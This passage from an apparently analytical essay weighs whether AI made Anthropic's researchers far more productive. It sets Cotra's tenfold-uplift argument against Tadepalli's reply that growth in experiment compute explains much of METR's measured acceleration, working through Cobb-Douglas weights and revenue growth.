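Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Progress comes partly from growing training compute, which faster researchers don't affect. Suppose software had accounted for 60% of progress and compute for 40%. For total progress to double while compute grows at its old rate, software progress must be (2 − 0.4)/0.6, or about 2.7, times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

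Software progress depends on labour and experiment compute. If the two have equal weights in a Cobb-Douglas function and compute follows its earlier trend, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold, and Anthropic staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

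A tenfold uplift would break with the history of programming tools. It would match the improvement that Brooks doubted any single development could bring within a decade, and it would apply to a researcher's whole job. It is also about four times Kwa's estimate for the second quarter of 2026. Newer models and help with tasks other than coding could account for part of the difference, and extra experiment compute could account for much of the rest.

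### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, observes that a laboratory whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute, because researchers with more ideas and faster code can use more experiments. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not growth in the compute used for experiments.

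Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's function, with weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. If AI multiplies research labour by K, and each unit of compute costs the same however much the company buys, the most profitable response is to multiply experiment compute by K as well. Software progress then becomes

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

times as fast. Labour accounts for 55% of that increase (measured in logarithms) and compute for 45%. Applying the split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI leaves 44% for AI's direct effect on labour and 36% for compute. The remaining 20% comes from other causes.

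This would also shrink the uplift that Cotra's argument requires. Under Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of about 6 is needed to make software progress 2.7 times as fast if compute stays on its old path. If experiment compute rises in step with labour, an uplift of 2.7 is enough, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. That is close to Kwa's 2.83. These numbers are rough, but their closeness means METR's finding does not by itself imply a tenfold uplift.

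Tadepalli's argument is weakest where it infers the rise in compute from Anthropic's incentives, without figures. A company can't always get more chips at the same price, and it may have to take them from customers or from training runs. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, gives Tadepalli's calculations for these cases. If compute gets more expensive as the company uses more, the company adds less of it, and labour accounts for more of the combined effect. But the cost of an extra unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute before labour's share reached 80% instead of 55%. In that case, Anthropic would have increased its compute by less than a third as much as constant costs would justify.

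Tadepalli finds such a slow response hard to believe, since dividing up compute is one of the main decisions a frontier laboratory makes. Interviews in METR's report also suggest that experiments have multiplied. One researcher said that only ideas and compute held them back, no longer code. This is some evidence that demand for experiment compute rose, though the researcher evidently did not get as much as they wanted.

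The split also depends on the weights given to labour and compute. METR's 80% would be nearly right if labour had a weight of 0.9, but AI companies seem to spend more on research compute than on staff. With Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds weight for compute, AI's direct share would be about 27%.

Anthropic might instead have bought the extra compute because its revenue was growing quickly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put that growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and noted that more revenue pays for more compute. If Anthropic would have expanded its experiments anyway, some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI did not come from more productive researchers.

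METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because they may be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the uplift nor the extra experiments, and an attribution of 80% is fair. But a forecast of a software intelligence explosion depends on what would have happened without the additional compute. In the example above, an uplift of 2.7 without that compute would have made software progress only 1.7 times as fast.

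METR reports no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli accepts this but says it is because Anthropic can buy more, which a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could not do. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also had the analysis of possible bottlenecks removed from the report. Like earlier programmers, Anthropic's researchers seem to have got better tools and more computing power at the same time. Unlike employers in the 1970s, Anthropic presumably knows how much experiment compute each team used.
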